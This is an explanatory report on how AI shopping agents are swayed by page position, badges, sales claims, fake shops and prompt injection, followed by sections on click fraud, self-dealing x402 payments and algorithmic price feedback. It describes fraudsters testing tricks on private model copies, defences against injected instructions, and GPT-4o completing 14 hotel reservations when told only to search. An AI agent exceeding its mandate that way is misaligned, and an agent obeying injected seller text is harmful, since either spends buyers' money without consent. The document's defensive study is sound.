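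All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose it about five times as often in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top increased its sales as much as roughly halving its price.

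The "Overall Pick" badge also had a large effect, raising a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. The "Sponsored" badge lowered the same 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Agents responded sensibly to price, and about as strongly as human shoppers do. A 1% price rise reduced sales of a product with a small market share by about 1.6% to 2.2%.

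Allouah and colleagues then had a selling agent rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. With eight products on the page, the average share is 12.5%, so these are valuable gains from rewording a description. But in three quarters of the tests the new description made no statistically significant difference, while the most successful one, for a phone cover, added 23.6 points.

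The results on position seem to conflict with those from Magentic Marketplace, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the search results. Qwen3-4B, however, picked the third business up to two thirds of the time. The results probably differ because agents in Magentic Marketplace could question the businesses before choosing, so their choices depended on the order of the replies rather than the order of the list.

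### The price of a sales claim

How often a claim wins a sale is an imperfect measure of its power, because two claims that both win every time can differ greatly in strength. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured strength in money. They showed an agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one. Then they raised that product's price in steps. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the agent still chooses the product when it costs a fraction *g* more, the sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest *g* for which

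*S*(*g*) ≤ ½

Each product appeared first in half the trials. The main dataset covers 113,472 trials with seven models, shopping for headphones and coffee machines.

At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. It kept choosing them until they cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 pair. It also chose headphones described with a neutral factual sentence nearly every time at equal prices, but a 2% higher price cancelled that effect. The table gives the equivalent price differences for headphones for some of the models. The researchers separately tested Jev, which produces a probability for each option instead of text.

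| Claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Top seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

The experiment treated all these claims as true, so an agent had some reason to believe them. But the agent could not check them, and a false claim in the same words would have worked equally well. A dishonest seller therefore has an incentive to claim 100,000 customers rather than 1,000.

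Price-equivalents also depend on how strongly a model responds to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller even when it cost more than twice as much as the other product, mainly because the model hardly reacted to price. The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking, since rewording the task shifted GPT-4o's figures for the strong claims by up to eight points.

Agents seem to respond to different tactics from people. Sellers commonly use scarcity to persuade people, but Buecheler and colleagues found that it was worth at most 2% to any model whose response they could measure. Allouah and colleagues found that it had no effect or slightly reduced sales. In a Brown University thesis, Shulman found that OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing agent, mostly ignored scarcity, but claims of popularity could lead it to buy the more expensive of two products with the same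 rating.

### Fake deals and fake shops

Most of the models in these experiments are old, but a test from November 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026), Manic describes 6,156 Christmas shopping trips by nine AI models, which bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips. Claude Opus never bought it, so if each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time.

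Scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and shopping agents often can't tell them from the originals, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that the data company Spokeo found 65 sites imitating 60 brands.

In a larger test, the firm Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. The test covered 6,795 answers, according to the Russian-language article *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites, which included impostors and sellers of knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers,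 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% made no comment and 9% warned the shopper. If the three chatbots answered equally often, about one answer in twenty recommended a risky site. Focal News gives a higher figure from Podqi, over 18%, but that figure includes invalid sites as well as fraudulent ones.

Small brands and questions about regional websites caused the most problems. Scammers can also exploit shops that have closed. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website. Landymore reports that ChatGPT directed shoppers to a fake one, which an agent can't compare with a genuine site.

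In a case described by the security company F-Secure, ChatGPT found a fake boutique's sweater, reduced from $199 to $59.99, and repeated the shop's claim that only six were left. It also mentioned some bad reviews and suggested paying by credit card for protection. That was good advice, but an agent that pays through the x402 protocol doesn't get that protection.

All these tests of fake shops examined chatbots' answers, and a person could still have backed out before paying. An agent with permission to buy would remove that safeguard, but it might inspect the shop more closely than a chatbot answering a quick question does.

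### When buyers make the same mistake

A trick that fools one buying agent may fool every other agent that runs on the same model. Human shoppers differ more in what they notice and believe, so a trick that fools one of them usually fails on most others.

Suppose 10,000 people shop for themselves, and a fraudulent offer has a 1% chance of fooling each of them, independently of the rest. It will fool about 100 people, almost certainly between 60 and 140. At $5 per victim, the fraudster takes about $500.

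Now suppose all 10,000 use agents with the same model, and a new trick has a 1% chance of working on that model. If it works, it works on every agent. The average number of victims is still 100, but there is now a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 10,000. As with spam filters, the fraudster can also test tricks on a private copy of the model first. After testing 459 different tricks, the fraudster has a 99% chance of having found one that works. At a tenth of a cent per test, the search costs 46 cents, and the successful trick brings in $50,000. Testing has raised *p* in the fraud profit condition from 1% to nearly 100%.

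Real agents are less uniform than this, because a model can give different answers to the same question. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Yet in up to 100% of runs in the same experiment, models recommended a company that didn't exist. A trick may therefore still work on every agent, even when their ordinary answers vary.

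A trick does less damage when buyers' agents run on different models. If it works only on a model that serves 40% of buyers, it can reach 4,000 of the 10,000. Checking the choice with another model may also help, as Claude Opus's record with the fake deal suggests, whereas checking with the same model may repeat the mistake. But models from different developers can share a weakness. Prompt injection worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B and on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

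An update also affects all of a model's users together, so it could create or remove a weakness for millions of buyers at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. None of these studies measured losses across many buyers at once, so it remains unknown how closely real agents' mistakes coincide.

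### Defences

One proposal is to make all sellers submit structured offers with the same fields. In tests so far, structure alone has not been enough. Allouah and colleagues gave agents a plain data list with no images, and the agents still favoured certain positions and the "Overall Pick" badge. With Jev, putting the product details in a structured format raised the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim from 2.0% to 10.8%. The order proposals in Magentic Marketplace were also structured, and agents still took the first one. A format that excluded sales claims and allowed only verified facts might work better, but none of these experiments tried one.

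Instructions to the agent have mixed results. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore position made little difference. When they also told agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to it and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" badge, although some position bias remained. Adding the price instruction is free and seems worthwhile for a buyer who mainly wants a low price.

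Random ordering is fairer to sellers because none always has the best position, but it doesn't make the agent choose better. An agent that always takes the first option will now choose at random. Buecheler and colleagues found that the 10,000-customer claim was worth 16.2% to GPT-4o when the product came first, 10.1% when it came second and 12.9% when each order was equally common, so shuffling leaves much of the claim's influence. A more useful precaution would be to run the choice twice, reversing the order the second time, and reject any result that changes. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, similarly measures a model's preferences only after the model passes a check for first-proposal bias.

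The obvious remedy for first-offer bias is to compare a minimum number of sellers. In the earlier example with prices between $8 and $12, waiting for three offers saves a dollar. The agent must wait for the replies and compare them, because contacting more sellers is not enough, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash showed. Ordinary software could enforce this by holding back all offers until three have arrived or a deadline has passed. None of the studies of buying agents tested such a rule, and the closest evidence is about selling agents. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid and captured 1.5% of the available gain. After training, the agent first tried its list price on all three buyers and captured 84.7%. This is a single example, but it suggests that training can teach an agent to look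 beyond the first offer.

Developers can defend against prompt injection by separating data from instructions. One model with no access to money reads the seller's text and extracts a few fixed details, such as price and size. Another model, which never sees the original text, makes the choice. An instruction hidden in a description then can't directly reach the agent that pays. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Allouah and colleagues tested this design, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed its resistance without it. Separation also doesn't stop sellers from lying. An invented award would pass through as another product detail, and the agent would need a record the seller doesn't control to discover that it was made up.

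## Fake clicks and fake demand

An agent that distrusts a seller's description can look for figures the seller didn't write, such as the seller's number of past customers, but sellers can inflate those too. Whenever money or a place in a ranking depends on a count of clicks, views, buyers or payments, somebody gains by adding to the count, and a program can add millions of false entries. Online advertisers have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years.

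### Who gets the money from a click

An advertiser can pay for each view of its ad, each click on it, or each resulting sale. Search engines mostly charge per click. Suppose a bicycle shop pays $1 for a click on its ad. If the ad appears on the search engine's own page, the search engine keeps the dollar. It also places ads on other websites, whose owners are called publishers. For those clicks, it typically keeps 30 cents and pays the publisher 70 (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, 2014). Many publishers pass the ads on to smaller sites for a cut, and those sites may do the same, so the search engine often doesn't know where the click took place.

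A publisher can therefore earn money by clicking on the ads on its own site. A rival bicycle shop can click on the first shop's ads to use up that shop's daily budget, then take over the better position without raising its own bid.

A well-known newspaper would lose its reputation and advertising income if it faked clicks. An obscure site has little to lose, because if the network throws it out, it can rejoin through another middleman. Its expected penalty *F* in the fraud profit condition is therefore close to zero. Some middlemen also mix fake clicks with real ones from honest sites, which makes the total look normal.

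### When advertisers' bids absorb the fraud

In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, argued that click fraud would correct itself, because advertisers would pay less for clicks that brought fewer sales. He called it "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen." Wilbur and Zhu, in *Click Fraud*, examined this idea with a model in which two advertisers compete for one position. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid for each click. Let *n* be the number of customers who click in a day, *r* the number of fraudulent clicks, and Δ the value to an advertiser of holding the position all day. If both advertisers know *r*, each bids

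*b* = Δ / (*n* + *r*)

Suppose the position is worth $300 a day to one bicycle shop and $160 to another, and 100 customers click each day. Without fraud, the shops bid $3.00 and $1.60 per click, and the winner pays the other shop's bid, for a total of $160. If publishers add 25 fake clicks a day, a fifth of the clicks are worthless, so the shops lower their bids by a fifth, to $2.40 and $1.28. The winner then pays $1.28 for each of 125 clicks, which is still $160.

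Schmidt was right about this case, but honest publishers still lose money. If all the clicks come through publishers, who receive 70% of the money, the honest ones' earnings fall from $112 to $89.60 a day, and the fraudsters take the $22.40 difference.

The result changes if advertisers can't predict the fraud. Suppose 100 fake clicks arrive on one day in four and none on the other days, which still averages 25 a day. A click is worth $1.60 to the weaker shop on a clean day and 80 cents on a bad one. The shop can limit its losses on bad days by setting a budget, so it is willing to bid the average, $1.40. The stronger shop wins and sets no budget, because a click is worth $1.50 to it even on a bad day. It pays $140 on clean days and $280 on bad ones, or $175 on average, which is $15 a day more than the search engine would earn without fraud.

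If the position is worth $160 to both shops, the search engine earns less. The winner now stops paying after 100 clicks, so on a bad day its rival gets the position for half the day at no cost. This makes winning less attractive, so the price falls to $1.20 a click and the search engine earns $120 a day.

The winner's budget also gives its rival a reason to cheat. With 100 fake clicks on a clean day, the rival could exhaust the budget halfway through the day and take the top position for the other half, which is worth $80. At a tenth of a cent per click, the attack would cost the rival 10 cents. The winner could discourage this with a larger budget, but would then pay for more of the publishers' fake clicks.

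Search engines therefore have good reason to fight fraud where competition is close, and less reason where one advertiser values the position far more than the others do, as a hotel chain might when people search for its name. Wilbur and Zhu suggested that a neutral party audit search engines' fraud detection. *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks* (Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya, 2008) presents a more optimistic model, in which better filtering benefits search engines as well as advertisers and publishers. Google's *Description of Methodology* describes outside audits of its counts of clicks and invalid clicks, so advertisers no longer rely entirely on Google's word.

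### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess was a botnet, like Storm, but earned its money mainly from click fraud. By August 2013 it controlled an estimated 1.9 million computers. One part of its software opened a hidden browser window, visited a publisher's site and clicked on an ad. When the computer's owner clicked on a search result, another part, which Pearce and colleagues call Serpent, sent them to an advertiser's site instead, and the ad network recorded a click from a publisher's site.

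Serpent was designed to defeat smart pricing, a defence that lowers the price of clicks from publishers whose visitors seldom buy. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, two publishers each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, of whom ten buy. One publisher adds 100 fake clicks, so only 5% of its clicks lead to a sale, against the other's 10%. The ad network then halves the price of that publisher's clicks, so the fake clicks earn it nothing extra. But Serpent's visitors were real people who had just searched for something related to the ad, so some might buy.

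Microsoft disrupted the ZeroAccess botnet in December 2013. The researchers compared the timing of the disruption with click records from a large ad network and identified 54 sellers of traffic whose clicks came mostly from the botnet. They estimated that it made about a million fake clicks and cost advertisers about $100,000 a day. They call this a coarse estimate because they had to extrapolate from one network to the whole market. The botnet was inactive for six months and then returned on a smaller scale, according to Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again*.

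### Methbot, 3ve and ads.txt

Criminals also fake views. The operators of Methbot rented data-centre servers that loaded video ads on counterfeit web pages and imitated a person scrolling and moving a mouse. They told advertisers that the ads were appearing on well-known sites. A related scheme, 3ve, used infected home computers, whose internet addresses looked more like those of ordinary viewers. American prosecutors brought charges over both schemes in 2018, and a New York jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021. Prosecution can raise *F* considerably, but in these cases it took years, and investigators had to identify the people behind the programs.

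Methbot relied on advertisers being unable to check who was allowed to sell space on a site. To address this, the IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, introduced ads.txt in 2017. This is a text file that a publisher posts on its website, listing the companies and accounts that may sell its ad space. If someone offers space on a newspaper's site through an account that isn't on the newspaper's list, the buyer's software can reject the offer.

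An ads.txt list only helps if buyers check it, and it doesn't show that a person saw the ad. A fraudster can also set up a site, list itself as the authorised seller and send bots there. The list doesn't stop an authorised reseller from mixing in fake traffic either. Clicks from the ZeroAccess botnet could have passed the check whenever the publisher had a valid contract to show the ads.

### When an honest visitor is a bot

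These defences mostly try to distinguish people from programs. Shopping agents make that distinction less useful, because a program may now be visiting on behalf of someone who wants to buy.

In an early experiment, *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (Stöckl and Nitu, 2025) tested agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's Operator on a mock hotel-booking site with banners and ads that resembled ordinary listings. The agents responded mainly to keywords and structured data such as prices, and they didn't ignore or systematically avoid ads. A follow-up, *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), found that adding descriptive labels to a page's code could make agents reliably click on ads they had previously ignored. A publisher paid per click could therefore attract more clicks from honest agents without running any bots. These models are old, but newer agents also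 browse pages with ads. Search Engine Land reported a software company's warning that ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, can click on paid ads and that ad networks can't distinguish those clicks from a person's.

The value of an agent's click depends on how many ads the agent opens for each purchase. Suppose people and agents both buy on one shopping trip in five, and a shop earns $20 on each sale. A person who opens four ads per trip makes 20 clicks per purchase, so each click is worth $1. An agent that opens 40 ads per trip makes 200 clicks per purchase, so each is worth 10 cents. At 80 cents a click, advertisers would profit from people and lose money on agents, even though nobody has cheated. But if the agent uses price data to narrow its choice and then opens only one ad, it makes five clicks per purchase, and each is worth $4.

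Ad-measurement companies don't yet separate honest agents from fraudulent traffic. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, filters out tens of millions of AI-associated ad requests a week, and counts agents as invalid traffic even when they identify themselves. This protects advertisers from paying for worthless views, but publishers earn nothing from an honest agent's visit. Publishers may then block such agents, which gives the agents' operators a reason to disguise them. Zagorski argues in *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that the industry should distinguish trusted agents from fraud, since they help decide what people buy. His company, DoubleVerify, sells ad measurement and would benefit from this change.

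The Media Rating Council, the industry's standards body, has not yet settled the matter. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists the exposure of "human-involved" agents to ads as a grey area, and the council expects to finish new standards in early 2027. *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the council prefers the word "invalid" to "fraudulent" because fraud implies intent, which measurement can't always establish.

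Websites can't rely on what an agent calls itself. *Visibility and Control to Protect Against AI Agent Commerce Fraud* (Guhathakurta, 2026) reports HUMAN's finding that 16.7% of requests that appeared to come from ChatGPT's browsing tool were fake. HUMAN also found agents adding false labels to links on a news site so that visits seemed to come from social media. A cryptographic signature can prove which company runs an agent, but not that a person asked it to shop.

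### Self-dealing in x402 payments

Owners can fake demand with their agents' payments as well as with clicks, because an owner can pay one of its own accounts and keep the money. This self-dealing removes the expense that might otherwise make a payment better evidence of demand than a click. Ling and colleagues judged about 85% of x402 payments on Base to be either fictitious or internal to linked wallets. They found the usual signs of fraud of little use, because honest agents also pay around the clock, in identical tiny amounts, and often from wallets that a single company has funded.

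The researchers therefore traced where each group of wallets got its funds and where the sellers sent their receipts. They called a payment fictitious only if a wallet paid itself or the money provably never left the group. In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of one another. In four other groups, sellers received $779,489 and sent none of it to anyone outside the group.

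In a larger group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one seller. The seller received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the wallets' original funder. Because the other 2% left the group, Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious. They make no claim about the owners' intentions. A company that manages wallets for many customers might also record real purchases as payments within one group.

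The owners could benefit from a high count because public indexes rank x402 services by their number of payments, and some projects promote their own tokens by pointing to payment activity. The payments cost them very little because facilitators paid the blockchain fees. The 337-wallet group lost $6,917 on its payments, or about 0.02 cents each. When the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the period. The fee probably contributed, but several large groups were also winding down within days of the change, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

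Traders in NFTs, digital collectibles recorded on blockchains, also faked demand when marketplaces competed on trading volume. Dune's *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum* estimates that trades meant to simulate demand made up 58% of volume in 2022.

Much x402 activity is also artificial by other estimates, but the estimated share varies. Jun (2026), in *x402 on Polygon*, reports that the data company Artemis flagged an average of 64% of transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps its exact rules secret so that projects can't evade them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compares three figures for one 30-day period: $24 million in press reports, about $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter.

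Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which also relies on Artemis, counts 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing known fake and test activity. Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million payments on Base that reached anyone outside the payer's group. Visa's figure covers more blockchains, but its filter probably also misses many payments between linked wallets.

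*Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge's (2026) analysis for the company TRM Labs, covers $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that, or $154,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from AI agents. Hodge assumes that an agent pays varying prices, so the test would mistake the coffee importer's agent for a simple script if it made the same one-cent purchase every morning. Hodge acknowledges that this may lead to an underestimate.

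One case on the Polygon blockchain shows how hard it can be to tell fake demand from real demand. In January 2026, 30 new wallets began making one-cent payments to a service that collects social media data. They made 1.93 million payments in two weeks, about the same number each day from each wallet, and then nearly stopped. Jun couldn't determine whether this was a large data-collection job or an attempt to inflate the service's figures. Tracing whether the service sent the roughly $19,300 back to the wallets' owner would help, although a sale can be real even if the buyer and seller know each other.

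### Paying for sales instead of clicks

An advertiser can avoid paying for worthless clicks by paying a commission on completed sales instead. This also removes the problem of agents that open 40 ads for every purchase, but it changes who can cheat.

| Advertiser pays for | Fraud by the publisher | Fraud by others |
|---|---|---|
| Each click | Uses bots to click on ads | Rivals click to use up the advertiser's budget |
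| Each completed sale | Makes fake purchases, or takes credit for sales it didn't cause | The advertiser hides sales |

Suppose 1,000 clicks lead to 20 sales of $200 each. The advertiser could pay 40 cents a click or $20 a sale, and would owe $400 either way. If a publisher adds 1,000 fake clicks, the advertiser owes another $400 if it pays per click and nothing more if it pays per sale. To fake a sale, the publisher has to buy something for $200. The publisher profits if it collects the commission and then returns the goods, or if it uses a stolen card. The advertiser can prevent the first trick by holding back commissions until the return period ends.

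The advertiser can cheat too. If it reports only 12 of the 20 sales, it saves $160. Wilbur and Zhu note that when Google tried charging per sale or other customer action in 2007, it required advertisers to use its own tracking software.

Taking credit for someone else's sale may be the easiest fraud to commit with agents. The operator of a shopping agent could add its own referral code just before the agent pays for something the buyer had already chosen. Because the sale is real and the buyer is satisfied, a fraud filter wouldn't catch it and the buyer wouldn't complain. Commissions also give operators a reason to let their agents buy too readily. In Stöckl and Nitu's experiment, GPT-4o completed 14 reservations when it was told only to find or look for a hotel.

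With x402 payments, a referrer can check sales on the blockchain, so sellers can't easily hide them. But a fake sale costs very little if the buyer and seller have the same owner. If a marketplace pays a one-cent reward for each sale and charges a fee of a tenth of a cent, an owner who makes a million sales to itself earns $9,000. If the reward is smaller than the fee, the owner loses money on every sale.

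## Prices set by machines at speed

Prices can mislead agents even when everyone is honest, whereas fake clicks and payments are meant to mislead them. Many sellers use programs to set their prices, and these programs often react to prices that other programs have just set.

### A $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for the out-of-print textbook *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the listings and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules.

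Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook, which made it very slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if anybody ordered one, so it needed a margin. Each rule makes some sense alone. Together, they multiplied the price every day by

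0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. The more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57 when Eisen spotted the pattern, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 eight rounds later. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. If the price increases had also started from $134.97, they took about 51 rounds, or just over seven weeks, to reach the peak.

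More generally, if one seller sets its price at *a* times the other's, and the other sets its price at *b* times the first's, prices grow exponentially when *ab* is above 1 and fall toward zero when it is below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% will halve their prices in about 35 rounds. The booksellers had weeks to notice the rise because they changed prices only once a day. With one round a second, the price would have gone from $135 to over $23 million in less than a minute. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the rise.

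### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, feedback between programs caused a brief, steep fall in American share prices. The fall began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only on the electronic market of the Chicago exchange operator CME. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trades of every account in that market. They also quote the official report on the day by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American share and futures markets.

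At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within a very short time, were among the first buyers. But such traders avoid holding much, so they soon had to sell again, often to one another. The 16 most active accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500.

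The selling program counted this activity as volume. In the 14 seconds to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A program that aims for 9% of volume would respond by selling about 2,400 more contracts. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here traders were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. Payments between one owner's x402 wallets create the same false impression of demand, although on 6 May it could arise without anyone intending it.

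By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could place and cancel orders but no trades took place. The market reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 in three minutes, according to the CME chairman's Senate testimony (Duffy, 2010).

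By then, some traders had bought cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which pushed share prices down too. Many shares kept falling after the futures recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund, whose contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. But volume is a poor measure when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The fund wanted to sell more than twelve times as many contracts as all the intermediaries together were ever willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, so the crash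 didn't require their programs to malfunction.

### Knight Capital

A single faulty program with authority to trade can do as much damage to its owner. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning.

One of Knight Capital's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 a technician installed new code for it on seven of its eight servers but missed the last. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped this function once an order was filled, and had not tested the function again. The new code reused the setting that had turned on the old function. When customers' orders reached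 the eighth server on 1 August, they started the old function, which kept trading because nothing stopped it when an order was complete.

The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. It lost about $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't generally read such messages. While looking for the fault, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated the old function there too. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the program. If the positions built up evenly, they passed that limit within the first second.

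An agent can make a similar mistake if it loses track of what its principal already has, as one did in Project Deal when it bought a duplicate snowboard. The one-time number in an x402 payment doesn't prevent duplicate purchases, because the agent can sign a second authorisation.

### Spoofing

Unlike Knight, which deceived nobody, a spoofer deliberately feeds other traders' programs false information by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. These programs read the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell, where large sell orders suggest that the price is about to fall.

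Navinder Sarao, a trader from west London, spoofed the market for E-minis. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he adapted ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices. The software moved the orders with the market, keeping them at least three or four price levels from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to reach them. Sarao could buy while the price was artificially low, cancel the fake orders and sell when the price recovered. The smallest price change in an E-mini is worth $12.50 per contract. If fake orders lowered the price by two steps, a spoofer who bought 100 contracts and resold them after the recovery would make $2,500. The cost of each attempt, *c*, is close to zero because the fake orders are not meant to be filled.

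Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, six years after the Flash Crash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted placing thousands of fake orders between 2009 and 2014 and gaining at least $12.8 million. Fortune (2016) reported that the CFTC sought more than $38 million from him and a permanent trading ban. Two weeks after the crash, Duffy testified that CME's staff had reviewed trading in a period with over 3 million messages and found no evidence of improper activity. Yet the CFTC later alleged that Sarao's program had been running for more than two hours just before the crash, creating close to $200 million of fake selling pressure.

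A court order described by the CFTC (2016) found that this contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. It was probably not the main cause of the crash, because the mutual fund actually sold $1.9 billion of contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause.

Agents that negotiate in plain language are easy targets for similar tricks. A seller could have fake buying agents ask about a bicycle to make it seem popular, or a buyer's agent could invent a cheaper quote from another shop. An enquiry or a claimed quote commits nobody to a trade. If agents considered only signed offers that the other side can accept until they expire, a spoofer would risk having to complete the trade.

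### Halts, price bands and limits

The most direct remedy for feedback is to pause trading, which breaks the loop and gives other buyers time to arrive. The E-mini began to recover as soon as its five-second pause ended, which is encouraging, but this is a single case and the price might have recovered anyway. The pause also didn't protect shares, which traded elsewhere. After the crash, American exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares and later added price bands, which prevent trades too far from the recent average price.

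Price bands block trades at extreme prices but not large numbers of trades at ordinary ones. Knight had a rule that kept orders within 9.5% of the best current price, but it didn't cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The SEC reports price moves of more than 10% for only 37 of the 154 stocks, so even a 10% band that covered those orders would probably have let most of the unwanted trades through.

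Pre-trade limits are better suited to that failure. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers' systems to block orders that exceed a preset amount of capital, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, but Knight hadn't connected its limits to the program that sent the orders. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. Knight fixed that fault but didn't check whether other programs could send erroneous orders.

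Exchanges can also undo bad trades, and on 6 May they cancelled share trades made at prices that were 60% or more off. Cancelling trades takes time and creates uncertainty. Some share trades were still unsettled on 10 May, whereas CME Group reported no cancelled or disputed trades in stock index futures. Cancellation can also hurt a trader who bought shares and sold futures, because it may undo only half of the deal. Traders who fear this have less reason to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed. Clear rules about which trades will be cancelled reduce the problem.

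### What an agent market would need

An exchange can use these remedies because it sees every trade in its market, timestamps them all by one clock and can refuse the next one, but agents mostly trade without a party that can do these things.

| Remedy | What an agent market would need |
|---|---|
| Trading halt | Someone able to stop sales or payments everywhere the goods trade |
| Price band | Comparable goods and a reliable, time-stamped record of recent prices |
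| Pre-trade limit | Software outside the AI model that checks each purchase before payment |
| Cancellation | Payments that can be reversed and goods that can go back |

A large marketplace comes closest to an exchange. Amazon hosted both booksellers, knew when each changed its price and could have frozen the listings once the price reached, say, ten times last month's. x402 has no equivalent. A facilitator can refuse to process payments, but a seller can switch to another facilitator or do the checks itself. Each blockchain sets the order of its own payments, but x402 payments run on many blockchains, and pausing one might affect the others as little as the E-mini's pause affected shares.

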